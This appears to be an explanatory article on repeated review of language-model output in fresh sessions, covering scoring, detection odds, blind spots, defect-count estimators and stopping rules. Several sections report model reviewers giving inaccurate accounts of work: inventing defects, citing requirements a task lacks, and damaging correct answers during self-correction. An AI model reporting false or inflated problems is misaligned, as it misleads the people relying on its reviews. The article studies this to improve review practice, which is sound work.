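# Repeated self-review by language models in fresh contexts: when to stop and how far to trust it

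## What a review round with cleared context is

A large language model works only from its context: the instructions, conversation and files in the current session. When a user starts a new session, nothing carries over unless the user or the software copies it across. People who work with these models use this to check work the models produce. They have a model produce a piece of work, give the finished work to a new session and ask what is wrong with it, correct what needs correcting, and then give the corrected version to another new session.

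A review round is one complete pass in which a model reads the work and reports what is wrong with it. A fresh context is a new session that holds the work and the review instructions but nothing from earlier sessions. According to *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), one review session uses roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while a typical session that produces the work uses 50,000 or more. A later round often reports a defect that an earlier one did not, so somebody has to decide when to stop and how far to trust a round that reports nothing.

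### The loop in a small example

Suppose a model writes a 200-line program that reads a bank's transaction file and prints monthly totals for each account, and the program contains six defects. Nobody running a real review loop would know how many defects there are.

By now the session that wrote the program also contains the user's requests, some abandoned attempts and the reasons for each choice. In Song's protocol, the user keeps only the finished text. A new session receives that text and a standard prompt that lists five checks: whether the facts and figures are right, whether the work contradicts itself, whether it would work in its intended setting, whether a reader could misunderstand it, and whether anything important is missing. For each problem, the reviewer gives a location, a type, a severity and a suggested fix.

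Round one on the bank program produces eight findings, three of which are defects: the program skips transactions on the last day of the month, rounds each amount before adding, and crashes on an empty file. The session that wrote the program fixes all three, but its fix for the empty file makes the program exit without writing its log. The user clears the context, so round two starts with no record of round one. The new reviewer reports the missing log and an older fault that makes two customers with the same name share one total. After those repairs, round three produces only a complaint about a variable name. The user had decided beforehand to stop at the first round that reported nothing worse than a naming problem (a stopping rule), so the loop ends.

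| Round | Defects present | Findings | Defects found | False findings | Nitpicks | Defects after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 (three fixed, one created) |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Two residual defects, that is, defects still in the work when the loop stops, go out with the program.

Versions of the loop differ mainly in who may change the text and how much the reviewer sees. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a setup in which only the builder can write and the reviewer, a different model, has read-only access so that it cannot make fixes without reporting them. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding tool Claude Code, describes a reviewer that runs in a fresh context and sees only the changed lines and the criteria for judging them. The session that wrote the change then fixes the reported gaps and asks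 for another review.

### Scoring a round

A finding is anything a reviewer reports as wrong with the work, and a defect is something that is actually wrong with it. A false finding describes a defect that doesn't exist. A nitpick is a finding that is true or arguable but too minor to justify a change.

Telling a nitpick from a defect takes judgement. Anthropic, in an example from its code-review documentation, labels one finding "Important" (refreshing a login token can collide with logging out, which leaves old sessions active) and another "Nit" (a function silently returns zero on malformed input). Many programmers would call the second a bug. The label matters for the loop because a clean pass is a round with no findings, or with none above a stated severity. Round three of the bank program is a clean pass only under the second definition.

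Three measures recur in the experiments. Precision is the share of findings that are defects, and recall is the share of defects that the reviewer finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Round one above has a precision of 3/8, or 0.375, a recall of 3/6, or 0.5, and an F1 of 0.43. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low when either is low. For example, a reviewer that flagged all 200 lines would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.03. Its F1 would be 0.06, while the ordinary average of the two would be just over 0.5.

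Measuring recall requires knowing how many defects exist, which nobody knows for ordinary work, so experimenters plant errors. Song planted five in each of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and a scoring program matched findings to them by line position, shared keywords and error type. A finding that matched no planted error counted as a false positive, even if it was a real mistake. The model that generated the 30 pieces may well have made unplanted mistakes, and reporting one would lower a reviewer's precision. This is one reason to treat the absolute scores as approximate and give more weight to comparisons made with the same scoring.

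### Three designs that go by the same name

"The model reviewed it several times" can describe three quite different procedures.

In repeated review of unchanged work, each fresh session reads the same text, which nobody edits until all the rounds are over. If the prompt also stays the same, any difference between two reports comes from the reviewer's own variability. The experimenter can then estimate detection probability, the chance that one round reports a given defect, and count how many new defects each extra round adds. More rounds will not reveal a blind spot, which is a defect whose detection probability is at or near zero for that reviewer and prompt. The experimenter learns of a blind spot only by planting the defect beforehand or checking some other way.

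Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested a condition of this kind on the same 30 pieces with their 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews together reached a recall of 0.620, against 0.529 for one review, but precision fell from 0.297 to 0.168. Part of that fall occurs because Song counts a second report of the same error against the reviewer. With duplicates left out of the published averages, precision still falls, from roughly 0.34 to 0.24. The two-review condition was run only once, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

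In the bank-program loop, the work is edited between review rounds, which is what most people do at work. With an independent check, such as a test suite or an answer key, this kind of review can measure whether the work ends up better than it began. The number of findings per round is much harder to interpret. Round two of the bank program found one defect that round one had missed and one that the editing had created, but a simple count would record both as new defects.

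*FormaTheoria* (2026), a project that turns mathematical literature into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, ran such a loop on fourteen sections until a review agent accepted each one. Three sections passed at the first review, seven at the second, three at the third and one at the fourth, for 30 rounds in all. *FormaTheoria* treats this as evidence that the review affected the process, but not that the reviewer's judgements were accurate, because one rejection may contain several findings and several rejections may concern the same unresolved issue. According to the paper, establishing accuracy would take records of each issue and an independent assessment of the accepted texts.

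Song's first paper went through a small loop of this kind. One session drafted it, and a second found 15 errors, two of them critical mismatches between the abstract and the results tables. After the corrections, a later session that concentrated on the references found ten more errors, including seven entries with invented or wrong author names. The earlier reviews had missed those names, but the later session may have found them more because it had a different assignment than because it was another look. Song concedes that the episode does not show how many rounds are enough, since there is no count of the remaining errors. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim about a longer loop, that under its protocol, stopping after one pass would have left unresolved the defects that later passes found.

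In same-session review, the simplest case of repeated review within one session, the model that wrote the work also judges it with the whole conversation still in its context. A second request for review adds the first review to that context. This design can measure the effect of repetition when earlier rounds stay in context, but it cannot produce independent reviews, because each report depends on the ones before it. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of code review over many rounds, catalogues errors that come with such a history. Models flag repaired defects as new or stop mentioning unrepaired ones. Most of the models tested got worse over successive rounds. The code also changes from version to version, so the benchmark mixes the effects of a growing history with those of edits, and its results provide little evidence about how reviewers with cleared context would judge a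 fixed text.

### From self-refinement to separate sessions

The idea of having a model criticise and revise its own output became popular in 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model to write a draft, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using the feedback. The feedback and rewriting steps alternated up to four times, or until the feedback indicated that no more changes were needed. Later authors usually describe this as review within one session, which is roughly right, although the feedback step received only the task and the current draft, while the rewriting step received all earlier drafts and comments.

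Across seven tasks the method gained about 20 percentage points on average, with most of the improvement in the early iterations. On a task that required sentences containing 20 to 30 given words, the score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7. Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 moving only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent and ChatGPT giving the feedback "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures by hand and traced only 6 per cent to a rewrite that misapplied good feedback. In the rest, the feedback had misidentified where the error was or proposed the wrong fix.

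In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct its answer with no outside feedback. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of review and revision, and to 89.0 after two. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 in the first round. The change in accuracy depends on two rates. The repair rate is the share of faulty items that a round of review and editing makes correct, and the damage rate is the share of correct items that it makes faulty. Because only nine of the 200 answers were wrong at the start, a damage rate of about 5 per cent would cancel even a perfect repair rate.

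Huang and colleagues attribute the gains that earlier studies reported on the same kind of task to the use of the answer key. Those studies stopped the loop as soon as an answer was right, which keeps the damage rate at zero. With the key, GPT-4 rose to 97.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues also objected to Self-Refine's word-inclusion task, where the opening prompt had not clearly told the model to use all the words. ChatGPT had gone from 44.0 to 67.0 with self-refinement, but a clearer opening prompt gave 81.8 without refinement, and adding the refinement steps then lowered the score to 75.1. Part of the reported benefit of review therefore came from stating the task properly. These results are for 2023 models, mostly on reasoning questions with short answers, so they are not a reliable guide to the size of the losses in current systems or in the review of long documents.

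A year later, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that the hard part is producing the feedback. Models can usually revise well when given reliable criticism. But the survey found no fair demonstration, on general tasks, of a model improving its best first answer using only criticism it was prompted to write. They allow for exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues recommend that researchers measure the quality of the feedback as well as whether the final answer improved.

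Later work did more of that and moved the review to a separate session. Song scored the findings themselves and found that reviewing in a fresh session worked better than reviewing a second time in the original session, but not reliably better than reviewing there once. Meanwhile, coding agents (models that edit files and run programs with little supervision) began to work for long stretches, and fresh-context review became a routine part of that work. In one guide, Anthropic advises that an independent check matters more the longer the agent has worked unattended, and warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

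A long list of findings is therefore poor evidence that a round was worth running, and an empty list may mean only that the reviewer missed defects. Two questions matter for any such loop: does another round find real defects, and does a clean round mean that few remain? In the bank program, round two found real defects, but round three reported none while two remained in the code.

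## How many defects repeated passes can be expected to find

If each pass is an independent draw from the model, enough passes will almost certainly catch any given defect that the reviewer has some chance of reporting. They won't catch the other defects or show how many there are. People who run review loops often leave out this limit and argue that enough passes will find nearly everything. In *Assume Wrong by Default*, an essay for developers who use coding agents, Phoenix (2026) treats passes as independent and claims that the chance of catching any given defect "approaches 1 as passes increase", so a developer can push the error rate as close to zero as they like.

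### The formula and what it assumes

Let p be the detection probability of one defect. One round misses it with probability 1 − p. If rounds are independent, two rounds both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and k rounds all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. So the chance that at least one of k rounds reports the defect is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each round has a 30 per cent chance of finding a defect, three rounds have a 66 per cent chance of finding it and ten have a 97 per cent chance. At 10 per cent per round, the table in Phoenix's essay gives 65 per cent for ten rounds and 88 per cent for twenty. Phoenix also mentions bugs that appear in only 5 per cent of samples. A developer would need 59 rounds to have a 95 per cent chance of catching such a bug.

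The essay ends with rounder figures of 70 per cent correct after one pass, 90 after three and 99 after ten. Phoenix reports no measurements to support them, and no single value of p produces all three, because a reviewer that caught 70 per cent of defects in one pass would catch 97 per cent in three.

The formula applies only if p is above zero, which rules out blind spots, and stays the same from round to round. The rounds must also be independent, and the edits between them must add no defects. The loss of correct answers in Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests that edits often do add defects.

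Independence means that missing a given defect in one round does not change the chance of missing it in the next. Two fresh sessions with the same text and prompt come close to this because nothing passes between them. They can still have exactly the same blind spots, because p depends on the defect, the model and the prompt, and all three stay the same when the user clears the context.

Some published loops don't meet the conditions that their authors rely on. Phoenix's prompt asks the model to fix "the work that you have been doing", which makes it a same-session review. Loth, in *Iterative review-fix loops remove LLM hallucinations*, recommends at least two rounds because the second gives the model another independent chance to catch each error. But in Loth's loop the later rounds read only the most recent fixes, so they can't catch an error that round one missed in a paragraph nobody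 edited.

### A worked example with twenty defects

Suppose a document contains 20 defects: ten easy (p = 0.5), six hard (p = 0.1), and four blind spots (p = 0). After each round, someone repairs every defect found in that round and damages nothing.

In round one, the reviewer finds an average of 10 × 0.5 = 5 easy defects and 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 hard ones, for a total of 5.6. After each round, on average, half of the easy defects and nine tenths of the hard ones present at its start remain.

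| Round | Easy defects found | Hard defects found | All defects found | Defects left after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.60 | 5.60 | 14.40 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.54 | 3.04 | 11.36 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.49 | 1.74 | 9.62 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 8.56 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 7.86 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 7.34 |

After round five the document still has about 0.3 easy defects, 3.5 hard ones and all four blind spots, even though finds per round (the fourth column) have fallen by almost 90 per cent. Nearly all of that fall comes from the easy defects running out, while finds of hard defects drop by only a tenth each round. Someone who sees only the fourth column could wrongly conclude that the loop has nearly finished its job.

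The sixth pass may well find no new defects, ignoring false findings. The probability of first finding a given defect in that pass is 0.5⁵ × 0.5, or 1/64, if it is easy and 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or 0.059, if it is hard. The probability that the pass finds no new easy defects is therefore (63/64)^10 = 0.854 for the ten easy ones, and the probability that it finds no new hard defects is 0.941^6 = 0.694 for the six hard ones. Multiplying the two gives a 0.59 probability that it finds nothing new.

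If the sixth pass is clean, an average of about 7.5 defects remain, made up of 0.16 easy, 3.39 hard and 4 blind. A seventh pass is then clean with probability 0.65, and if it is, the average falls only to 7.3. If the sixth pass does find something, fewer defects remain after repair, about 7.0 on average, because the total here is fixed at 20 and each repaired defect is subtracted from it. A user who doesn't know the total would more likely take a late find as a sign that others remain.

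Without the four blind spots, the same document would still have a clean sixth pass with probability 0.59, so a clean pass is no evidence about whether the blind spots exist. It is weak evidence against the hard defects, since a document without those would give a clean sixth pass 85 per cent of the time. Extra rounds help find defects that the reviewer could have reported but happened not to. Thirty rounds would bring the expected remainder down to about 4.3, but no number of rounds would bring it below four, because the four blind spots would remain.

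A loop can also level off because it damages correct items, which is easy to confuse with the effect of blind spots. Loth uses a formula in which each round keeps a correct item correct with probability 0.9 and repairs a faulty one with probability 0.4. Accuracy climbs towards 80 per cent and levels off there. This ceiling comes from the 10 per cent damage rate, and if that were zero, accuracy would reach 100 per cent. Loth attributes the missing 20 per cent to errors that the model cannot recognise, but the formula includes no such errors, because every faulty item has the same 40 per cent chance of repair in every round. Real loops probably have both problems, and blind spots would lower the ceiling further.

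### Estimating the total from two rounds

People running a real loop don't know the values of p, but they can sometimes estimate the number of defects from how the results of different rounds overlap. The methods come from biology, where people have long needed to count animals they cannot see all at once.

For two reviews of unchanged work, the simplest method is capture-recapture. A biologist catches some animals, marks them, lets them go, and later checks what share of a second catch carries marks. In a review, a defect that both rounds report counts as a recapture. If round one finds n1 defects, round two finds n2, and m appear in both lists, the estimated total is

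N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the two reviews find 12 and 10 defects, with six in common. The first review found six of the ten defects that the second found, so its detection rate looks like 60 per cent. If its 12 defects are 60 per cent of the total, the total is 20. Together the reviews found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, which leaves four unseen.

When someone repairs the work between rounds, the second reviewer cannot find the same defects again and there is no overlap to count. The removal estimate uses the fall in finds instead, as a biologist might who traps animals and doesn't put them back. If every defect has the same p, round one finds n1 = N × p and round two finds n2 = N × (1 − p) × p. Dividing the second by the first gives 1 − p, and rearranging gives

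N = n1² / (n1 − n2)

When the counts are small, a single defect can change this estimate a lot. The bank program started with six defects. Round one found three and round two found two, which gives an estimate of 9/1 = 9. But the editing had created one of the two defects found in round two, and leaving it out gives 9/2 = 4.5. If the second round finds as many defects as the first, the formula gives no answer.

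In the 20-defect document, two reviews of the unchanged text are expected to find 5.6 defects each, with 10 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.01 = 2.56 in common, so capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 31.36/2.56 = 12.25. With repairs between the rounds, the expected counts are 5.6 and 3.04. Their difference is again 2.56, so the removal estimate is also 12.25. The two rounds would find 8.6 different defects, so either method would give an estimate of about 3.6 remaining, when the true figure is 11.4.

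The agreement is not a coincidence. Summed over all defects, the expected overlap is the total of p², and so is the expected drop from round one to round two. Both estimates therefore come to the square of the total of p, divided by the total of p². That equals

N / (1 + c²)

where N is now the true number of defects and c is the coefficient of variation of p, its standard deviation divided by its mean. The result is correct only when every defect is equally easy to find, and otherwise it is too low. Blind spots increase c, so they push the estimate down further. In the extreme case, where the reviewer always reports some defects and never reports the rest, two reviews agree completely, and the estimate of unseen defects is zero however many there are. Close agreement between two sessions may thus reflect good reviewing or a sharp divide between what the model notices and what it doesn't.

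False findings cause the opposite error and raise the estimate. If the two reviews with 12 and 10 defects each also contained four unrecognised false findings, and none of these matched, the formula would give 16 × 14 / 6, or about 37, instead of 20. The two errors might cancel, but there is no reason to expect it. Song's single fresh reviews had a precision of about 0.3, so someone has to judge a model's findings before applying any of these methods to them.

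### Estimators based on defects seen once

With more than two reviews of unchanged work, it helps to count how many reviews reported each defect. Let f1 be the number of defects that exactly one review reported and f2 the number that exactly two reported. Many defects seen once and few seen twice suggest that plenty more remain unseen. The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into an estimator, now known as Chao1, which adds a correction to the number of different defects observed, S:

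N = S + f1² / (2 × f2)

Five reviews of the unchanged 20-defect document would find, on average, 12.1 different defects, with 3.53 seen exactly once and 3.56 exactly twice. Putting those averages into the formula gives an estimate of 13.9. That is closer than the estimate from two rounds, but still below the 16 defects the reviewer can find and well below the total of 20.

The Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, instead estimates the probability that the next report will describe a new defect. The estimate is f1/n, where n is the total number of reports, counting repeats. The five reviews would produce 28 defect reports on average, so the estimate is 3.53/28, or about 13 per cent. About 9 per cent of the defect reports in a sixth review would actually be new, so the estimate is a little high. The four blind spots don't affect the estimate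 because the reviewer will never report them.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same fraction for deciding when to release software. They treat each observation as a user's encounter with a bug, so f1/n estimates the chance that the next user will meet a bug not seen in testing. Unlike a plain count of defects, this estimate depends on how often users meet them, so ten defects behind an obscure menu may matter less than one on the sign-in screen. They also show that the fraction overestimates this chance on average, which is safer for a release decision than underestimating it.

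In a single sample, the estimate can fall below the true value, so it is a weaker guarantee than the word "bound" suggests. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated 25 encounters with 20 equally likely bugs. The estimate averaged 0.293 against a true value of 0.277, but it reached or exceeded the true value in only 53 per cent of samples. With 100 encounters, it did so in 89 per cent.

Their argument depends on who does the sampling. They contrast users with fuzzers, programs that feed machine-generated inputs to software, because the bugs a fuzzer often triggers are not necessarily the ones users often encounter. The same must be true of the bugs a language model often finds when reading code. Five model reviews can be used to estimate what a sixth would add, but they don't measure the risk to users.

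These estimators also need a count of how many times each defect was found, which many loops don't keep. If someone repairs each defect as soon as a round reports it, every defect appears once, so f2 is zero and f1/n is always 1. Keeping one merged list without counts has the same effect. The counts also depend on recognizing when two reviews describe the same defect in different words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good-Turing and Chao1 to repeated sampling from language models, warns that grouping outputs by their wording leaves paraphrases separate and inflates the number of singletons. In a review loop, this would make the number of defects still to be found look larger than it is.

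### How the estimators performed on human reviewers

Software engineers have been trying these methods for half a century. In 1972 Mills proposed planting artificial defects before testing and using the share that testers found to estimate the number of real ones. Critics objected that planted defects are usually easier to find than natural ones, so the method overstates the share of real defects found and underestimates their total. A year later, Basin proposed a version with two testers, in which the defects found by the first took the place of planted ones.

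In 1992, Eick and colleagues brought capture-recapture to software inspection, where several people read a document separately before they meet. They didn't know how many defects their design documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors' impressions agreed with the estimates. This is weak support, since inspectors who all missed the same defects would have no reason to doubt a low estimate.

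*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports a better test. It used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in which six to eight software professionals read each requirements document. The documents were 16 to 27 pages long, and the experimenters had put 15 to 29 known defects into each, mostly errors from the document's own development. Two people had merged the readers' lists so that differently worded reports of one defect counted once. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six readers from these records and compared each team's estimate with the true count.

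The study compared four models. The simplest assumes that every inspector is equally likely to find every defect. The second lets inspectors differ in how likely they are to find defects, the third lets defects differ in how easy they are to find, and the fourth allows both. For the third model, it tested Chao's estimator and the jackknife, which also adds a correction based mainly on defects that only one inspector found.

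| Estimator | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| All defects and inspectors alike | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

With two inspectors, a typical jackknife estimate was less than half the true number. Chao's estimator for the model in which some defects are easier to find than others had a median error closer to zero, but its estimates varied much more and were sometimes enormously too high. It also fails when no defect was reported by exactly two inspectors. That happened in 13 per cent of cases with fewer than four inspectors, and in 20 per cent of the simulations with four inspectors and fewer than 12 defects.

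Briand and colleagues set 20 per cent as the largest acceptable median error and advised against using any estimator with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife. Estimates improved when the estimator allowed for some defects being easier to find than others, but allowing for differences between inspectors helped little. They caution that NASA's inspectors were experienced and that a more mixed group might give a different result. For repeated sessions of one model, differences between defects are likely to matter even more, because the reviewer is the same each time.

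Briand and colleagues found that scaling up new estimates to offset the shortfall in past ones did not work well for individual documents. If estimates are usually half the true number of defects, doubling them also doubles their random errors. With two inspectors, the correction raised the variance of the jackknife by a factor of 3.7. Estimates that were far too low stayed too low after the correction, while reasonable ones ended up too high. A team calibrating a model reviewer on old projects would face the same difficulty.

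Most other studies also find that the estimates are too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software work does not satisfy. They tested the method on a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. The estimates improved when they separated the errors that many readers found from those that few found and estimated each group separately, but the results were still too low or became too high, depending on where they divided the groups. A later experiment by Runeson and Wohlin with C programs consistently gave overestimates, apparently because the inspectors had already found almost all the defects.

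*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reported that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, and that there was little experience with the methods in actual projects. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008), using data from 73 inspectors, instead preferred estimators based on sample coverage, the Good-Turing idea, to the jackknife.

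None of these methods can account for a defect that every reviewer is certain to miss, because they estimate the number of hard-to-find defects from the few that reviewers do find. This is a bigger problem when the reviewers are sessions of one model than when they are people. A defect that one NASA inspector could not see might be obvious to a colleague with another background, whereas five fresh sessions of one model share the same training and prompt.

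### Estimates for language models

Researchers have recently applied these statistics to language models, mostly to count what a model can produce. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of Good-Turing to estimate how much a model knows, such as how many theorems, beyond what has appeared in its answers. Its sample sizes are around 100,000, whereas a review loop yields perhaps a few dozen reports. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) works with samples closer to that size, estimating how many different meanings a model's answers to one question can have. Counting only the meanings seen in a small sample gives too low a figure. Under a simple assumption about how common each meaning is, ten answers should miss at least one meaning if there are more than four.

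*Context Engineering* (2026) comes closer to defect review. It uses the two-sample formula to interpret one practitioner's model-run audits after the fact. It has no controlled experiment and covers only that practitioner, so it cannot show whether the estimates were accurate. The audit of its own manuscript also shows why the formula can be hard to apply in practice. The audit's five passes reported 12 findings, but each pass had a different job, such as checking the numbers or the references. Such passes find few of the same defects, and in capture-recapture a small overlap implies many unseen defects.

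Giving passes different jobs, or using different models, is still a sensible way to look for defects, even though it makes the estimate unreliable. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the benefit of combining methods depends both on how good each one is and on how strongly their failures are correlated. When one method is used twice on the 20-defect document, each round misses a randomly chosen defect 72 per cent of the time. If the two rounds' misses were uncorrelated across defects, both would miss it 52 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 57 per cent, because the defects that the first round misses are mostly hard for the second as well.

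If a different model had a 30 per cent chance of reporting each of the four blind spots, one round with it would find 1.2 of them on average. That is more than twice the 0.5 new defects of any kind that a sixth round with the original model would find. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs written as code, similarly recommends combining different models, or using a simulation to settle their disagreements, rather than sampling one model again. It also reports that one apparent blind spot in its results came from faults in the simulation-based answer key, so when no round reports a listed defect, it is worth checking that the defect is real before concluding that the reviewer missed it.

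## Rules for deciding when to stop

In the 20-defect document, an average of 7.5 defects remained after a sixth pass that found nothing. Someone running that loop would see only the empty report and would have to decide whether to stop or run a seventh pass. With a stopping rule, they make that decision before the loop starts, so fatigue doesn't influence it.

To apply the rules below, a program needs a record of each round: the findings, which of them someone confirmed as defects, and the text after editing. In these rules, k is the round that just ended.

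| Rule | Stop after round k if |
|---|---|
| Fixed number | k equals a number K chosen beforehand |
| One clean pass | round k has no findings, or none above a stated severity |
| Consecutive clean passes | the last m rounds were all clean, with m at least 2 |
| No new finding | every finding in round k matches one already on the list |
| Few new defects | round k added fewer than t confirmed new defects |
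| Only nitpicks | every finding in round k has the lowest severity grade |
| Estimated residual defects | the estimated total, minus the defects found, is below a target |
| Repeating edits | the edited text matches an earlier version, or the edits undo earlier ones |
| Cost | the expected benefit of round k + 1 is less than its cost |
| Outside check | the edited text passes a fixed set of tests |

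Any of these conditions except a fixed number of rounds might never be met, so a loop also needs a cap on rounds. The program should record whether the condition or the cap ended the loop, because a loop ended by the cap never met its stopping condition.

### Fixed counts and clean passes

Setting a fixed number of rounds means assuming that every piece of work needs about the same amount of review. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) argues that a fixed limit wastes money on easy inputs after the answer is already good, and may end the review of hard ones before the answer is finished. The limit can at least be based on measurement. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) set its limit at three because quality scores levelled off after about three loops. That result is a good reason to use the same limit for similar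 work, but only a weak reason to use it elsewhere.

Stopping at one clean pass assumes that the reviewer would have found at least one defect if any remained. If six defects remain and each has a 10 per cent chance of detection, a round misses all six with probability 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. Two rounds in a row miss all six 28 per cent of the time. A clean round leads to no edits, so the second round covers the same text and has the same blind spots. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* stopped its audit at one clean pass because another full round was expensive, but recommends two in a row for replications.

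Users can also get a clean pass by asking again. *ConSol* (2025), which applies sequential tests to repeated model answers, warns that checking after every observation and stopping at the first favourable result makes a false positive more likely. In a review loop, this happens when a user dismisses a round's findings as false and starts another round. If the six defects above remain unrepaired, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of three rounds will miss all six.

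### How false findings keep a loop running

A clean-pass rule can also run far too long. Suppose a reviewer's false findings average f per round and follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a steady average rate. A flawless work then gets a clean pass with probability e^(−f). The expected wait is e^f rounds for one clean pass and e^f + e^(2f) rounds for two in a row.

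| False findings per round (f) | Chance of a clean pass on flawless work | Expected rounds for one clean pass | Expected rounds for two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 51% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1.33 | 26% | 3.8 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 5% | 20.1 | 424 |

The values 0.67 and 1.33 come from a test in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, in which four models each reviewed a set of four short files with five planted defects three times. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.67 findings per run that matched no planted defect and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.33, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 had no such findings. Most of the unmatched findings described real inconsistencies that nobody had planted, so the true values of f were lower. But each model had only three runs, and a reviewer with an f of 1 would still produce no false findings in three runs about 5 per cent of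 the time.

Those files came to only 114 lines, and other reviewers do much worse. Song's single fresh reviews found about half of the five planted errors with a precision of about 0.3, or roughly six findings per review that matched no planted error. Even if half of those were real mistakes, f would be about 3, and a loop that required two clean passes would in practice always reach its cap, even on flawless work.

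Waiting for a clean round harms the text as well as costing money. If f is 3, the reviewer would report about 60 false problems in a flawless text before its first clean round. If the editing session acted on all of them and one edit in twenty broke something, it would introduce about three defects, though later rounds might catch some.

The Poisson assumption can make the estimated chance of a clean pass too low or too high. If half of all rounds contain no false findings and the rest average two, f is still 1, but the chance of a clean pass rises from 37 to 57 per cent. If the reviewer instead makes the same false complaint every time, no round is clean. As long as false findings occur independently of the defects, they don't make a clean pass stronger evidence that the work is sound, because they lower the chance of a clean pass by the same factor whether the work is sound or faulty.

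### Rules based on new findings

The no-new-finding rule ends the loop when a round adds nothing to the list of earlier findings, so a complaint that comes back every round doesn't keep the loop running. The reviewer can't see this list. After each round, a separate step compares each finding with the list by location and by the fault it describes.

Stopping when a review raises no new problems depends on matching complaints correctly to earlier ones. The loop runs too long if the matcher fails to recognise a reworded complaint or if the reviewer invents different problems each time. It can stop too early if the matcher merges two defects in the same line, or if a repair fails and the matcher discards the next report of the fault as a duplicate. To catch failed repairs, the program should count a complaint as new if it matches an entry marked "repaired".

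One rule is to stop when reviews find few new defects, such as fewer than one per round averaged over two rounds. Someone has to confirm the findings before they are counted. The rule assumes that few defects remain when reviews find fewer new ones. This was false for the 20-defect document, so the rule would stop too early there. Edits that create new defects delay stopping, because they keep the count up even when the original defects are nearly gone.

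Stopping when the estimated number of remaining defects reaches a target also tends to end the loop early, even though the rule looks stricter, because the estimates are usually too low. False findings that go unrecognised can prolong the loop.

### When only nitpicks are left

Few people would delay a release over a variable name, so the nitpick rule lets them stop once a review reports only minor issues like that, without waiting for an empty report. But the decision then depends entirely on the severity grades.

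When the reviewer grades its own findings, each fresh session has to apply the severity scale again. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* tested a written scale. High severity covered silent failures and mismatched data formats, medium covered misleading instructions and wrongly documented behaviour, and low covered cosmetic faults. Four models graded 18 defects from their descriptions, and the most common grade matched the author's for 13 of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for severity and 0.80 for the type of defect. With so few defects, the 95 per cent interval for severity ran from 0.01 to 0.81. A single disagreement over whether a finding is a nitpick or a defect can decide whether the loop ends.

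A separate judge is a better choice if it sees the work, the finding and the grading scale, but not the round number or the stopping rule, which might influence its grades. It also has to check whether the finding is true before grading it. A judge that reads only the finding will grade the consequence the reviewer described, so it could rate an invented crash as serious.

Invented problems tend to sound serious. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met their requirements, using more than 700 programming tasks that each had one correct and one faulty program. They sorted 4,190 of the models' explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48 per cent, the model claimed a logic error, often without a checkable example. Another 14 per cent relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13 per cent on an imaginary boundary error and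 12 per cent on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A stopping rule that ignores nitpicks would therefore still have counted most of these false findings, and each would have kept the loop running.

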